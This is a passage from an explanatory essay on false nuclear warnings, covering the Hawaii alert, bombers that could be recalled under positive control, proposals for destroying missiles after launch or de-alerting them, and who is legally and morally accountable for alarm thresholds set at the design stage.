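The software also did little to prevent the mistake. It listed live and test alerts in the same drop-down menu, under the same login, and showed the same prompt for both: "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" The prompt didn't show the alert's text again, and an officer who thought a missile was coming would obviously answer yes. According to the Benton Institute's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, the alert included an instruction to seek shelter immediately and a statement that it was not a drill.

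| Minutes after the alert | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | The officer's own phone sounds the alert, and the watch centre realises what has happened |
| 2 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false |
| 5 | Staff cancel the alert, which stops repeats but tells the public nothing |
| 13 | The agency posts a correction on Facebook and Twitter |
| 17 | The governor, who had not known his Twitter password, shares the correction |
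| 20 | Staff meet to discuss how to send a correction by the official systems |
| 24 | A manager logs in and writes the correction |
| 38 | The correction reaches phones, televisions and radios |

The agency knew within about a minute that the alert was false, so almost all of the delay came from staff not knowing how to correct it. They wrongly believed that they had to consult the Federal Emergency Management Agency first. Oliveira found that the agency had practised the checklist successfully 26 times, but that the 13 January drill was due to end at step 7 of 20 and no step covered a false alert. Practice had therefore made staff quick at sending a warning without teaching them how to retract one. Planners had already noticed that the checklist needed an "all clear" message, but nobody had written one.

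McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told a Senate committee that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert, because only one person in the room thought the threat was real. The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) immediately adopted such a rule. The rule works well against one person's misunderstanding, but it would have helped less at Volk Field, where the horn had convinced every pilot that the threat was real.

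### Obeying quickly and doubting well

According to the National Security Archive, Harold Brown told President Carter after the NORAD false alarms that false warnings were virtually inevitable but that "human safeguards" would keep them under control. Relying on those safeguards puts a heavy burden on training, because the same forces also train people to respond within minutes.

Obedience and doubt are easier to get together if different people are responsible for each. At Volk Field the pilots started their engines while a commander made a telephone call. In October 1973, during another DEFCON 3 alert, mechanics repairing a horn at Kincheloe Air Force Base in Michigan accidentally set off the alarm for the whole base. The bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines, but the duty officer recognised the mistake and recalled them before any took off. In both cases the first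 response was quick and could still be reversed. In Hawaii the supervisor was best placed to doubt but was out of the room, and the alert could not be undone once it was sent.

One person may still have to do both jobs, particularly the officer who assesses a warning. False alarms can make such officers more sceptical without making them better at telling a false alarm from a real attack. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* notes that many officers took the alarm of June 1980 less seriously than the one of the previous November. They were right, but they might have reacted the same way to a real attack. Patriot crews in 2003 had the opposite problem, because their fixed drills had given them little reason to question the machine. Petrov's superiors expected him to rely on the computer's verdict, but he did not, and he knew the software well enough to suspect it. Doubt based on such knowledge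 is more useful than general suspicion, and instructors can teach some of it by showing crews how their equipment fails.

Instructors can also include drills in which the right answer is not to act, such as a launch message with one wrong code or an attack that appears on only one display. If every drill simulates a real attack, a crew that always acts will get full marks. A few no-action drills prove little about any one crew, because a crew that would accept one bad message in twenty has a 60 percent chance of getting through ten of them without a mistake. They are worth holding mainly because they teach people that stopping is sometimes correct and force someone to write down what stopping involves.

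Poor supervision and a live terminal seem to have been more dangerous in the Hawaii case than surprise itself, though the case is often taken as a warning against surprise drills. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Botched Hawaii missile alert prompts advice on alert drills* (2018) reports that the agency held six missile drills in the eight days before the false alert, and that the FCC concluded such frequent drills, without proper safeguards, had made a false alert more likely. Other agencies normally schedule their drills. The same agency had run three surprise exercises in December with a written plan and a formal review, and Oliveira reports no false alert from those. The shifts that ran their own drills had no such controls. Oliveira recommended a separate computer for practice, much like the remedy NORAD adopted in 1980.

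Drills are harder to make realistic than safe. In September 1962 NORAD grounded civilian aircraft across the United States and Canada for an air-defence exercise with 906 mock attackers. The defenders attempted 1,118 interceptions and scored 675 simulated kills. NORAD was disappointed but thought its safety rules had restricted the defenders, so it was hard to tell how they would have performed in a real attack. Hayes makes a similar criticism of today's nuclear tests, arguing that they may overstate how reliably command and control would work in wartime.

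Nuclear launch drills are also limited because nobody dies if the crew gets it wrong. An officer who turns a key in a simulator shows that he knows the procedure, but not whether he would turn it believing that it would kill millions of people, or whether he would notice a discrepancy in the codes while believing that his own family was about to die. Commanders could learn more by letting crews think a drill was real, but the more convincing the deception, the greater the danger if the crew can do something irreversible. Strategic Air Command could send up its bomber crews without telling them whether it was a test because they could not go on to attack without a further order.

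## Bombers that can be called back

In the late 1950s Strategic Air Command (SAC) adopted a procedure that let its bombers take off on a warning that might be false. Crews flew towards their targets to a set point, then turned for home unless they had received a valid order to proceed. The Air Force first called this "fail-safe" and later "positive control". Planners chose the point and the rule long before any alarm, so this was control by design, but its purpose was to delay the decision to attack until people knew more.

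### The order to proceed

According to Air Force Global Strike Command, SAC aimed to keep a third of its aircraft on ground alert, with weapons loaded and crews ready for immediate take-off. In March 1958, the head of the Air Force argued for fail-safe in a memo published by the U.S. State Department as *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*. He thought early warning was poor and decisions were slow, and he expected future radars to report false targets. He argued that nobody would want to fire missiles on such a report, because they could not be turned back, but that bombers could be in the air "without the slightest risk" if the alarm was false. He had therefore told SAC's commander to launch the alert force automatically in a defence emergency.

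Time reported that headquarters would launch the bombers by sending a coded plan name to some or all of about seventy bases. Each crew would then fly to a point that varied with the mission. The crew had to turn back there unless it had received a further coded order, which it had to check with the base command. A later Time article on bombers already in the air, *SAC'S DEADLY DAILY DOZEN*, reported that two crew members and the pilot all had to authenticate the order before the aircraft headed for its target.

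Bomber crews had to turn back if they heard nothing, because radios fail. In the Air Force's tests, the order to proceed reached 95 percent of the aircraft. Suppose SAC sends up 100 bombers and every message has the same 95 percent chance of reaching each crew. After a false alarm, nobody sends an order and all the bombers come home. In a real war, about five would turn back by mistake. If crews instead had to attack unless recalled, a false alarm would end with about five bombers going on to bomb the Soviet Union. Even if messages got through 99.9 percent of the time, there would be roughly a one in ten chance that at least one crew missed the recall.

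A bomber's transmitter could also fail. The National Security Archive describes a trial in late 1958, called Head Start, in which crews received frequent radio messages that needed no answer. A crew could therefore follow its orders without transmitting, though headquarters might not know whether an order had arrived.

Once a crew had a valid order to proceed, silence no longer meant turning back. The crew would continue unless a recall reached it, so a broken radio could let a cancelled attack go ahead. Positive control therefore protected much better against a false alarm than against a president who gave the order and then regretted it.

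An enemy could also exploit the rule by destroying SAC's headquarters before it sent the order, so that the bombers went home. SAC kept a general in the air in a converted tanker, on twelve-hour shifts, to take over if headquarters was destroyed. Eisenhower's advance instructions covered the loss of the president. Both measures made a mistaken return less likely, but they also let more people send the bombers to attack.

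### A bomber and a missile compared

In an invented example, a bomber and a missile leave the United States ten minutes after a warning. The bomber flies 6,700 kilometres, roughly the distance from Maine to Moscow, at 840 kilometres an hour. It reaches its turning point after five hours.

| Time after the warning | Bomber | Ballistic missile |
|---|---|---|
| Just under 10 minutes | Crew prepares to take off | **Last point at which anyone can change the decision** |
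| 10 minutes | Takes off | Leaves its silo |
| 40 minutes | About 400 km from base | Warhead explodes |
| 5 hours 10 minutes | **Last point at which silence stops the attack** | |
| Just under 8 hours 10 minutes | **Last point at which a recall can stop the attack, if it gets through** | |

After a warning of Soviet missiles, the missiles would have landed or failed to appear within about half an hour. Leaders would then have had more than four hours to find out what had happened before the bomber reached its turning point. Unlike the Soviet Perimeter system, which was also meant to reduce haste, positive control needed a leader to be alive and in contact to order the attack.

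Bombers were slow, so a Soviet commander who saw them coming would have hours to prepare air defences and move forces. The bombers would also arrive much too late to destroy missiles that the Soviet Union was ready to fire. The physicist Richard Garwin told the American Archive of Public Broadcasting in 1987, in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, that even land-based missiles, which took thirty minutes to arrive, were too slow for that. The delay matters much less if the aim is to convince an enemy that retaliation will eventually come.

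A false alarm could also leave the force weaker for a time. Bombers that came home together would need fuel and their crews would need rest, and an enemy who had staged the alarm might attack then.

### Accidents on airborne alert

Bombers on the ground were vulnerable to missiles. The radars that the United States began to deploy around 1960 gave about fifteen minutes' warning, and a base that responded slowly might lose all its aircraft. SAC responded with airborne alert, keeping some armed bombers in the air at all times. In Head Start, B-52s from Loring Air Force Base in Maine flew continuously over Canada and Greenland for three months, refuelling in flight.

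In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its tanker over Spain, and the bomber's hydrogen bombs fell near the coast. None produced a nuclear explosion, but the Soviet Government complained in a 1968 statement that radioactivity had contaminated a considerable area of land and water. In January 1968 another B-52 crashed off Greenland with four hydrogen bombs on board. In a message to its ambassador in Washington, published by the Wilson Center, the Soviet foreign ministry demanded an immediate halt to such flights. By then the United States had ended routine airborne alert with nuclear weapons.

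Positive control could not have prevented either crash, because it governed only how crews handled orders. The accidents are a weaker argument against using the procedure with bombers that wait on the ground and take off only on a warning. Those bombers would spend far fewer hours in the air, but they might not take off in time.

### The Soviet complaint of 1958

On 18 April 1958 the Soviet Union asked the Security Council to stop American aircraft carrying atomic and hydrogen bombs from flying towards its frontiers. The CIA's *Soviet Propaganda on the Nature of the Nuclear War Threat* (1958) lists the arguments in the publicity campaign that followed: Soviet forces might mistake a Strategic Air Command flight for a real attack, American officers might fail to recall the aircraft in time, or a pilot might black out.

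Bomber crews would turn back unless they received an order to continue, so the concern that a recall might come too late was largely mistaken. A mistaken Soviet response was a more serious danger. A radar operator could see the bombers approaching but not the instruction that would send them home, so a precautionary take-off could start the kind of chain reaction that reporters asked the Pentagon about in 1980.

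The United States replied by proposing an Arctic zone of international inspection against surprise attack, as recorded in the UN's *Security Council Official Records, 817th Meeting* (1958). On 2 May ten members voted for it and the Soviet Union vetoed it. The American ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge, said the Soviet complaint was an obvious attempt to keep the bombers on the ground, where they would be "sitting ducks". The Soviet ambassador, Arkady Sobolev, called the American resolution propaganda and said only an end to the flights could prevent a spontaneous outbreak of atomic war. The Council then rejected the Soviet resolution by nine votes to one, with Sweden abstaining.

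Both governments were acting partly for public effect. In *Memorandum From Walmsley (IO) to Herter*, a State Department planning paper, Walmsley counted the chance to turn pressure on the Soviet Union as an advantage of an American resolution. But Lodge was right that grounded bombers were vulnerable, and inspectors might have noticed preparations for a surprise attack. They would have been less help to an officer with a few minutes to interpret a group of bombers on a radar screen.

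Eisenhower privately worried that Soviet leaders might mistake an American overflight for the start of a nuclear war. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on a Soviet protest in March 1958 records his remark that his own advisers had urged retaliation if Soviet aircraft seemed to be moving towards the United States, and he thought Soviet leaders might feel the same way.

The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Eisenhower and Herter* records that he was also distressed that press releases, which the Pentagon had apparently approved, had led to the April protest. Fail-safe had been public since November 1957. Publicity at least gave Soviet leaders a reason to think that approaching bombers might turn back. If the rule had been kept secret, they would have been left to assume that the bombers were attacking.

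### A command to destroy a missile

On 10 January 1984, a computer fault made it appear that a Minuteman III missile was about to launch itself. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* recounts that security forces hurried to park a truck on the silo lid. The officer in charge later denied that there had been any real risk. Still, the Air Force had a procedure for parking trucks on silos but none for stopping a missile after launch.

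In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, Sherman Frankel (1990), a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed fitting missiles in service with a means of destroying them after launch. He wanted something similar to the explosives that the United States already fitted to test missiles, which a safety officer could set off by radio if a missile went off course. He pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1971 to make every effort to render harmless or destroy a weapon involved in an accidental or unauthorised launch. The American government had not built the means to do so, despite the agreement and the meetings that followed it.

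In Frankel's design, sensors near the silo and infrared satellites would report every launch to a control centre. Only people entitled to order a launch could decide that one was unauthorised. The centre would then send the missile a secret number by satellite, and the missile would destroy itself if the number matched the one it carried. Frankel calculated that a transmitter of about twelve watts on a high satellite would be enough, so the main expense would be the satellites and the changes to the warheads' casings.

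Switching off the warhead would be simplest, but the country in its path would have no reason to believe it had been done. Frankel therefore wanted the destruction to be visible, with a message telling the other country where and when to look. Because an ordinary explosion might be faked, he thought the most convincing proof would be a very small nuclear explosion far above the Earth, which satellites could detect by its X-rays. But a nuclear explosion in space could frighten a government that did not trust the message.

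Under positive control, a bomber needs a message to continue. Frankel's rule is the opposite, because his missile continues unless it receives a message to stop. If the link failed, an unauthorised missile would therefore reach its target.

### Stolen codes and interference

The usual objection to a destruct mechanism is that an enemy might send the code and disarm the country that installed it. General Thomas Power, who commanded SAC, feared that agents with inside knowledge could use such a mechanism to turn the missiles into duds. Allen and Levin (2024), in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, cite Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control* for Power's fear, and say that SAC refused to put destruct charges on operational missiles for the same reason.

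An enemy would be very unlikely to guess the code. Frankel's example code is a string of 32 ones and zeros, which has about 4.3 billion possible values. If the missile accepted 100 attempts, an enemy would have about a one in 43 million chance of success.

Theft is a more serious problem. Frankel would change the codes regularly, store them in separate places and split some of them so that no single centre held a complete one. He would also add a "disable code" that leaders could use to switch off the missile's destruct receiver once they had made an irrevocable decision to attack. A stolen destruct code would then be useless.

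This is a good answer for a deliberate attack, but it does not work for a launch on warning. Leaders who launched on a warning and wanted time to check whether it was a false alarm would have to leave the receiver on. If the warning was real and the enemy had stolen enough codes, the enemy could destroy the retaliating missiles while the leaders were still checking.

Allen, a retired Marine general, and Levin, the head of a technology company, argue that encryption has improved so much that Power's objection no longer justifies leaving missiles with no way to be stopped after launch. They propose a receive-only link, with codes set immediately before launch. A president could use it while the engines are burning or during the roughly twenty minutes when the missile coasts through space. On re-entry, hot gas around the warhead would block radio signals until perhaps the last few seconds.

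Their argument is persuasive about the radio link but less so about the electronics behind it. They accept that the scheme depends on nobody having tampered with the missile's components. According to Futter's *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* (2016), senior American officials were considering cyberattacks that would disable enemy missiles and command systems before launch. Other governments presumably have the same idea, and a receiver built to stop a missile would be an obvious target. Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that the extra equipment would also make missiles more complicated and less reliable.

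### Would a way back encourage launches?

A president who believed that missiles could be stopped after launch might fire them sooner. Frankel mentions the worry that leaders would "play chicken" with nuclear weapons, and replies that forty years of nuclear history hardly suggest it. That history is weak evidence, because no president in those years had missiles that could be stopped after launch.

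Frankel also presents easier launching as an advantage. He argues that an enemy may doubt that a president with only a few minutes to decide would launch on warning. Being able to destroy the missiles would add about twenty minutes for checking the warning, so the threat to launch some of them would be more credible. Garwin had discussed the same connection earlier, and during the Carter administration he saw launch on warning as a way to strengthen deterrence, according to the National Security Archive. But the extra time makes the threat more credible only if it makes the president more likely to carry it out.

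The Air Force chief ordered automatic take-offs for Strategic Air Command's bombers because they could return. That was reasonable for bombers, which were still hours from their targets, but a missile launched as a precaution looks exactly like an attack and arrives in half an hour.

By General Korobushin's account, Soviet leaders would have had radar confirmation of an attack about fourteen minutes before impact. In a thirty-minute flight, a president who had fired on a false alarm would therefore have had about sixteen minutes to destroy the missiles before that confirmation. Some of Frankel's twenty minutes would come after it, while Soviet leaders were deciding whether to fire back. A message might persuade them to wait, but they would have to trust a government that had just launched nuclear missiles at them.

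Post-launch destruction therefore looks much better as protection against a single unauthorised missile than as a reason to fire many missiles before checking the warning. Frankel argued for it mainly as protection against unauthorised launch.

### Proposals to wait

*De-alerting of Nuclear Retaliatory Forces* (Garwin, 1997) describes a destruct mechanism with the same default as a bomber. A submarine's missile would destroy itself after launch unless it had already received an authorisation code, which might be valid for only a few minutes. The code would go to the submarine, so the missile would need no radio link that an enemy could attack. By agreement, the equipment would also signal to Russia that the code had been sent. The mechanism would stop a crew from attacking without authority, but it would not help a president who authorised a launch by mistake, because nobody could change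 the decision once the missile had left.

Garwin also considered ways to make a quick launch impossible. Crews could cover each silo with twenty metres of earth, which bulldozers would need hours to remove. Sensors in the earth would signal every minute or so that nobody had disturbed it, and the other side could check the signals. Submarines could patrol out of range of their targets.

Garwin recognized the main difficulty, which was that if both countries delayed their missiles and a crisis began, each would have a reason to get its missiles ready before the other. The Obama administration made the same objection to lower alert rates in its review of nuclear policy, quoted by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), arguing that an enemy might attack before the United States had finished restoring its forces. Garwin thought American submarines would protect the United States from the incentive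 to get missiles ready first, whereas Russia kept few submarines at sea and depended more on its silos.

A government could instead leave its missiles ready and promise not to use them until a nuclear weapon had exploded on its territory. The Canadian Pugwash Group suggests calling this "launch after detonation". A proposal in War on the Rocks would similarly replace launch under attack with a deliberate decision based on evidence that an attack had happened. Such a promise requires no physical work at missile sites and starts no race to prepare missiles, but forces and leaders, or their successors, must be able to survive the attack. The other side cannot verify the promise, and a frightened president could break it in minutes.

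Garwin's more modest ideas would reduce false alarms without adding any delay. Monitors on American silo lids could report every minute that the lids were still closed, and the United States could share its satellite warning data with Russia. Russia's own warning network had deteriorated after the Soviet collapse left several radars outside its territory. But either government could stop the signals in a crisis, when they would matter most, and their loss might look like preparation for an attack.

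### What today's forces can do

American bombers came off constant ground alert in 1991. According to *United States nuclear weapons, 2024* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2024), they do not normally carry nuclear weapons, although bomber bases store weapons that crews can load quickly. Normally, therefore, no armed bomber is waiting to take off when a warning arrives.

A loaded bomber in the air can still turn back, but the last chance to recall it may come earlier than it did in 1958. A B-52 on a nuclear mission now carries cruise missiles, which it would release far from the target. Allen and Levin write that nobody can recall or deactivate a cruise or ballistic missile in flight. Frankel's proposal would be comparatively easy to apply to a cruise missile, because it steers itself for hours. A coded message could send it to an empty stretch of ocean instead of blowing it up.

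About 400 land-based missiles are ready to launch. The Arms Control Association describes many safeguards against accidental or unauthorised launch, including software rules that make it much easier to prevent a launch than to permit one. The Pentagon says its alert system puts "surety over speed". These safeguards all work before launch. Allen and Levin wanted the Air Force to add a way to stop Sentinel, the missile due to replace Minuteman, after launch.

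Nobody can call back the American weapons that can leave within minutes. In a crisis, a president could have the bombers loaded and put on alert, which would restore an option that can be reversed for hours. Other governments would probably see the preparations and have to decide, as Soviet officers did in 1958, whether the bombers were getting ready to attack or only to escape.

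## Who answers for decisions made at the design stage

When someone launches a missile that can't be recalled, the people whose choices led to the launch may already have retired. If the launch was a response to a false warning, asking who was responsible can mean asking who caused the outcome, who is morally to blame, who is legally liable, or who must explain what happened and correct it.

The answers were different after the Patriot failure at Dhahran in 1991. The programmers whose clock calculation had a rounding error and the people who kept the battery running for days both helped cause it. The error did little harm in a battery that moved every few hours, so the programmers seem less to blame than the officials who had Israel's data and did not work out when the system would fail. Families of the soldiers killed could not sue the government, because since 1950 American courts have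 barred claims for injuries arising from military service. The Army's Patriot office still had to explain and correct the failure.

### Who knows what about a threshold

An alarm threshold depends on the work of many people. This is a simplified version of how one might reach a warning centre.

| Person | Decides | Knows best | May not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's engineer | How the program scores sensor readings | The program's weak points | What leaders would do after an alarm |
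| Tester | Which events to try | How often the program failed in tests | Whether a real attack would resemble the tests |
| War planner | How early a warning must come | How long the forces need to respond | How the program calculates a score |
| Approving officer | The threshold | The error rates in the test report | Which choices engineers made before the report |
| President and Congress | Whether to keep the option of launch on warning, and what to spend | The political risks | What the threshold is |
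| Duty officer, years later | Whether to believe an alarm | What is happening that day | Why the threshold is where it is |

The engineer knows most about how the program might fail, but the authority to choose the threshold belongs to the approving officer, who relies on a summary. A bad result can therefore come from a series of reasonable decisions, and each person can truthfully say that someone else made the important one. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands.

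### The responsibility gap

Machines that learn also make responsibility harder to assign. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. Nobody can fully predict a machine that forms its own rules from data, so there may be nobody we can fairly hold responsible for its mistakes.

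In *Killer Robots* (2007), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons. He argued that no one could fairly be blamed if such a weapon committed a war crime. The programmers could not foresee each choice it would make, and may have warned that it could attack the wrong target. The commander who sent it could not control those choices. Punishing the machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thought that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

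People can arguably be responsible for using something they know to be unpredictable. An official who approves a warning model expected to raise one false alarm every ten years cannot predict when one will happen, but has accepted that it will. It is harder to blame anyone for an error that careful testing would have missed, such as the false alarm that sunlight probably caused in the Soviet satellites in 1983. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for such an error, but someone can still be accountable for it, in the sense of having a duty to explain and correct it.

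### The moral crumple zone

Investigators may also blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the operator of an automated system can absorb blame and so protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve was stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that it had received the signal to close. Much of the early blame nevertheless fell on the operators.

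Petrov believed that Soviet investigators wanted to make him a scapegoat in 1983. The captain of the Gettysburg, who lost his command, is a less clear example. Investigators faulted people at other levels, but they also found his own decision unreasonable. Other cases don't fit Elish's pattern of blaming the operator. US Central Command blamed a transponder, not the Patriot crew, for the loss of the British Tornado, and nine leaders lost their posts over the cheating at Malmstrom.

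Elish's idea is still a useful warning about promises to keep a human in the loop. An officer with three minutes and one screen may have little chance of catching an error, but will be the obvious person to blame for missing it.

### What design records can show

Control by design can also make responsibility clearer. A duty officer's reasoning may survive only in memory, and memories of a frightening few minutes are unreliable. The crew of the Vincennes sincerely remembered an aircraft descending, but the ship's tapes showed it climbing. Designers and officials write specifications, test reports and memos as they work. Auditors were therefore able to establish when the Army learned of Patriot's clock problem and how vaguely it warned the crews.

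People who make decisions at the design stage also have fewer excuses. An official who had six months to examine a threshold cannot plead confusion or lack of time, as a captain under attack can.

Records help only if someone keeps them and they include reasons. NORAD's investigators never traced the cause of the 1979 false alarm. Written orders would have sent American missiles against China as well as the Soviet Union, but nobody seems to have recorded why China was included.

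### The Vincennes lawsuit

Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the US government for negligence in operating the Vincennes, and companies including General Electric, RCA and Computer Sciences Corporation for defects in the design of Aegis. A district court dismissed the claims. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in October 1992 in *Koohi v. U.S.*, with Judge Stephen Reinhardt writing the court's opinion.

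The defendants argued that the case raised a political question, meaning one that the Constitution leaves to Congress or the president. Reinhardt disagreed, because the Supreme Court had reviewed the Navy's seizure of two Spanish fishing boats in the war of 1898 and ruled that the owners must get them back. The families were also asking only for money, so judges would not have to tell the Navy how to operate.

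The claim against the government failed. People can sue it only where Congress has consented, and the main law giving that consent makes an exception for combat "during time of war", which the court decided included the undeclared fighting in the Gulf. Reinhardt gave three reasons for the exception: fear of lawsuits might make sailors too cautious in battle; war has countless innocent victims, and it would make little sense to compensate only those harmed by American negligence; and few Americans would want to punish service members for acting to save their own lives. The crew's carelessness made no difference because the exception depended on "the nature of the act and not the manner of its performance".

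The companies had no immunity of their own. But the court held that in combat neither the Navy nor its suppliers owed a duty of care to the people the Navy directed force against, and that a lawsuit against the suppliers would create such a duty. It noted that the airliner had left an airport shared with the military, was flying near a combat zone and had not communicated its civilian status to the crew. The last point needs qualification, because although the airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings, its transponder was sending a civilian code, which Aegis recorded.

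The first reason for the exception also applies poorly to designers. An engineer choosing what a captain's display will show is not in battle, and more caution at that stage would be welcome. The case ended before trial, so no court decided whether the display or the identification controls were defective, although the Navy's investigator had recommended looking at both. In a 1996 settlement with Iran, the United States agreed to pay the Iranian victims' families $61.8 million, without accepting legal liability.

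### When a contractor can be sued

American suppliers have a separate protection, the government-contractor defence, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a crash, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outwards, as the government's contract required. The Court held that a supplier is protected from such a claim if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of the dangers.

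The Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026) limited how far contractors can rely on similar reasoning in a war zone. In 2016 an employee of a subcontractor to Fluor, a military contractor, carried out a suicide bombing at an American base in Afghanistan. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise him as its contract required. A wounded soldier sued, and lower courts dismissed the case because it arose from combat. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that his suit could proceed because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he complained of. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits … Are Not Preempted* (2026), the decision also overturned broader protections that other appeals courts had recognised.

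Suppose the Air Force approves a warning program that should mistake no more than 1 in 10,000 harmless events for an attack. The program raises a false alarm, and a bomber taking off in response crashes into a house. If the program met the specification and its maker had disclosed the known dangers, the maker would have a strong defence. The defence would be much weaker if the maker had retrained the program without permission and tripled its error rate. It would also be weaker if the contract had specified a threshold but no error rate. In the Court's example, the government specifies only an air conditioner's cooling power, so the manufacturer remains answerable under state law for its safety features.

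These rules give suppliers a reason to ask for detailed specifications and to report problems, but they may also discourage suppliers from looking very hard for dangers they would then have to report. Nor do the rules ensure that damages match blame. The three dissenting judges pointed out that Fluor might have to pay all the compensatory damages even if the military was partly at fault, because the military is immune. They also feared that the parties would demand sensitive documents, which the government could perhaps withhold only by claiming they were state secrets. This problem would be much more likely in a case about missile warning.

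### Asking a court to stop launch on warning

Clifford Johnson, a computer professional from London, sued Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger in February 1984, after the United States deployed cruise missiles in Britain but before anything had gone wrong. His complaint, which appears in Neumann's *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems* (1985), an early email digest, asked a court to declare the capability to launch on warning in peacetime unconstitutional.

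Johnson argued that the response time was too short for the president, or anyone acting for him, to make a competent judgement. The system was therefore "essentially autonomous", and a computer error could start a war. In Johnson's view, this took away Congress's power to declare war and the president's power to command the armed forces, and violated the duty under the United Nations Charter to settle disputes peacefully.

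A district court dismissed the case that July, ruling that it was not for judges to decide. Three Ninth Circuit judges heard Johnson's appeal a year later. According to the transcript, *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985), the government's lawyer, John Penrose, said the issue was whether a court should consider launch on warning at all, not whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision" (an infamous ruling on slavery). He thought military and diplomatic policy belonged to Congress and the president.

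One judge restated Johnson's theory as a claim about control in advance. In this version, if a computer would decide whether to strike, then by deciding to install the system the president had already decided, without Congress, to fight a nuclear war under certain conditions. Penrose replied that Congress had approved the capability by funding it. The judge answered that funding does not amount to approval.

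The judges also questioned Johnson's lawyer, Claudia Brisson. She conceded that her argument did not cover defensive interceptors or a launch after fighting had begun. She also had trouble saying whether the complaint alleged that the capability already existed. One judge suggested that being able to respond might deter an attack.

Johnson never obtained the declaration he wanted. His factual claim was too strong, since American procedure required a presidential order, which no computer could give. But his argument about time is harder to dismiss, because a president with two or three minutes makes the final decision with little opportunity to judge it.

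The two cases leave courts little role in reviewing design decisions. Johnson objected before any harm had occurred, and the district court treated his complaint as a matter of policy. The families in *Koohi* sued after people had died and lost because the deaths happened in combat, and after a nuclear war there might be no court to hear a claim.

### Remedies inside government

Governments therefore have to create accountability mainly through their own procedures. An obvious first step is to put one official's name on each threshold. Nobody had authority over the whole of NORAD's 427M computer system in the 1970s, so nobody could be asked why it lacked a separate test computer. The name is most useful when recorded with a list of what the official saw before signing. Because of secrecy, the public may never learn the name, but superiors and inspectors can. If a system lasts thirty years,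 the official who approved a threshold will leave long before the equipment is retired, so each successor should have to sign again or change the threshold.

Recorded assumptions would help those successors if they were specific. A crew in Saudi Arabia could have checked its own situation against "This battery will run for no more than eight hours at a time", but not against "very long run times". But the people best placed to notice a false assumption may not have clearance to read it. Over decades, staff also stop noticing assumptions that have always been true.

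Certification before purchase requires someone to confirm that a system meets its stated requirements. Officials have the most power over a supplier before the government pays. Once the armed forces depend on a system, rejecting it becomes very difficult, as NORAD found with computers it had not wanted. But a certificate applies to one version in one set of conditions, and every new sensor or retrained model makes it less relevant. If the requirements are secret, few outsiders can judge whether they were demanding enough.

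Independent reviewers can look for errors that the designers share. Secrecy limits their independence, however, as it would with fail-safe reviews. In a system that is many years old, they may also find that nobody remembers how the oldest parts work. Specialists from other fields, such as aviation safety, would help if the government were willing to give them security clearances.

Dissent needs protection because people inside a programme often see a problem first. David Parnas could resign from the missile-defence panel and publish his reasons because he had a university post and his argument didn't depend on secrets. An engineer at a contractor who did the same might lose their career. Someone who objects to a classified threshold can usually go to an inspector general or a congressional committee, but not to outside experts who could say whether the objection is sound. An objection may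 also prove right only twenty years later, when it may be lost in a file. Reviewers should therefore receive past objections along with the design documents.

Expiry dates would force officials to reconsider old decisions. They suit advance permission to use nuclear weapons particularly well, because if the permission lapses, the decision returns to the president or a successor. With an expiry date, someone might have noticed before 1968 the order to attack China. An alarm threshold cannot lapse like this because the warning system needs some setting, so officials would have to specify a fallback beforehand. Officials can also come to sign renewals routinely, especially when few people are allowed to read the document and nobody outside can ask about it.

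### Engineers and acceptable risk

These procedures do not settle what engineers should answer for. In the earlier invented example of a warning system, a higher threshold reduced false alarms from one every 10 years to one every 100, but increased the share of attacks missed from 1 percent to 10 percent. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, the higher threshold prevents 0.09 false alarms a year and adds 0.00009 missed attacks a year. It is the better choice unless missing an attack is more than 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 100 a year, that figure falls to 100.

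An engineer can do this calculation but has no special knowledge of how likely an attack is or how much worse it would be to miss one. The answers depend on whether the country would launch on warning and whether its submarines could retaliate later. Those are political and military matters, and it would be unfair to blame an engineer for a choice that elected leaders made or should have made.

Engineers should answer for the accuracy of the error rates and for saying plainly what they could not test. They should also answer for choices they made without telling anyone, such as a change in training data that raises the alarm rate. Martin Moore, a software analyst, gave an example in Neumann's digest in 1985. He had written most of the central software for destroying stray rockets at Cape Canaveral. Failing to destroy one could have killed thousands of people, and a mistaken command could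 have destroyed a space shuttle. Nobody could fully test the system without blowing up a rocket. Moore thought the risk of failure was "acceptably low", and argued that good engineers should work on such systems because worse ones would otherwise take their place.

Moore was well qualified to judge whether the risk was low, but the people who lived near the launch site, and the officials who answered to them, should also have had a say in whether it was acceptable. Nuclear warning affects nearly everyone, and the public cannot see the threshold. The closest practical substitute for asking them is probably to have a congressional committee with security clearance examine the error rates and vote on them. A vote would at least record who made the decision. The government's lawyer could not name those people in 1985, when he said that Congress had approved launch on warning by paying for it.
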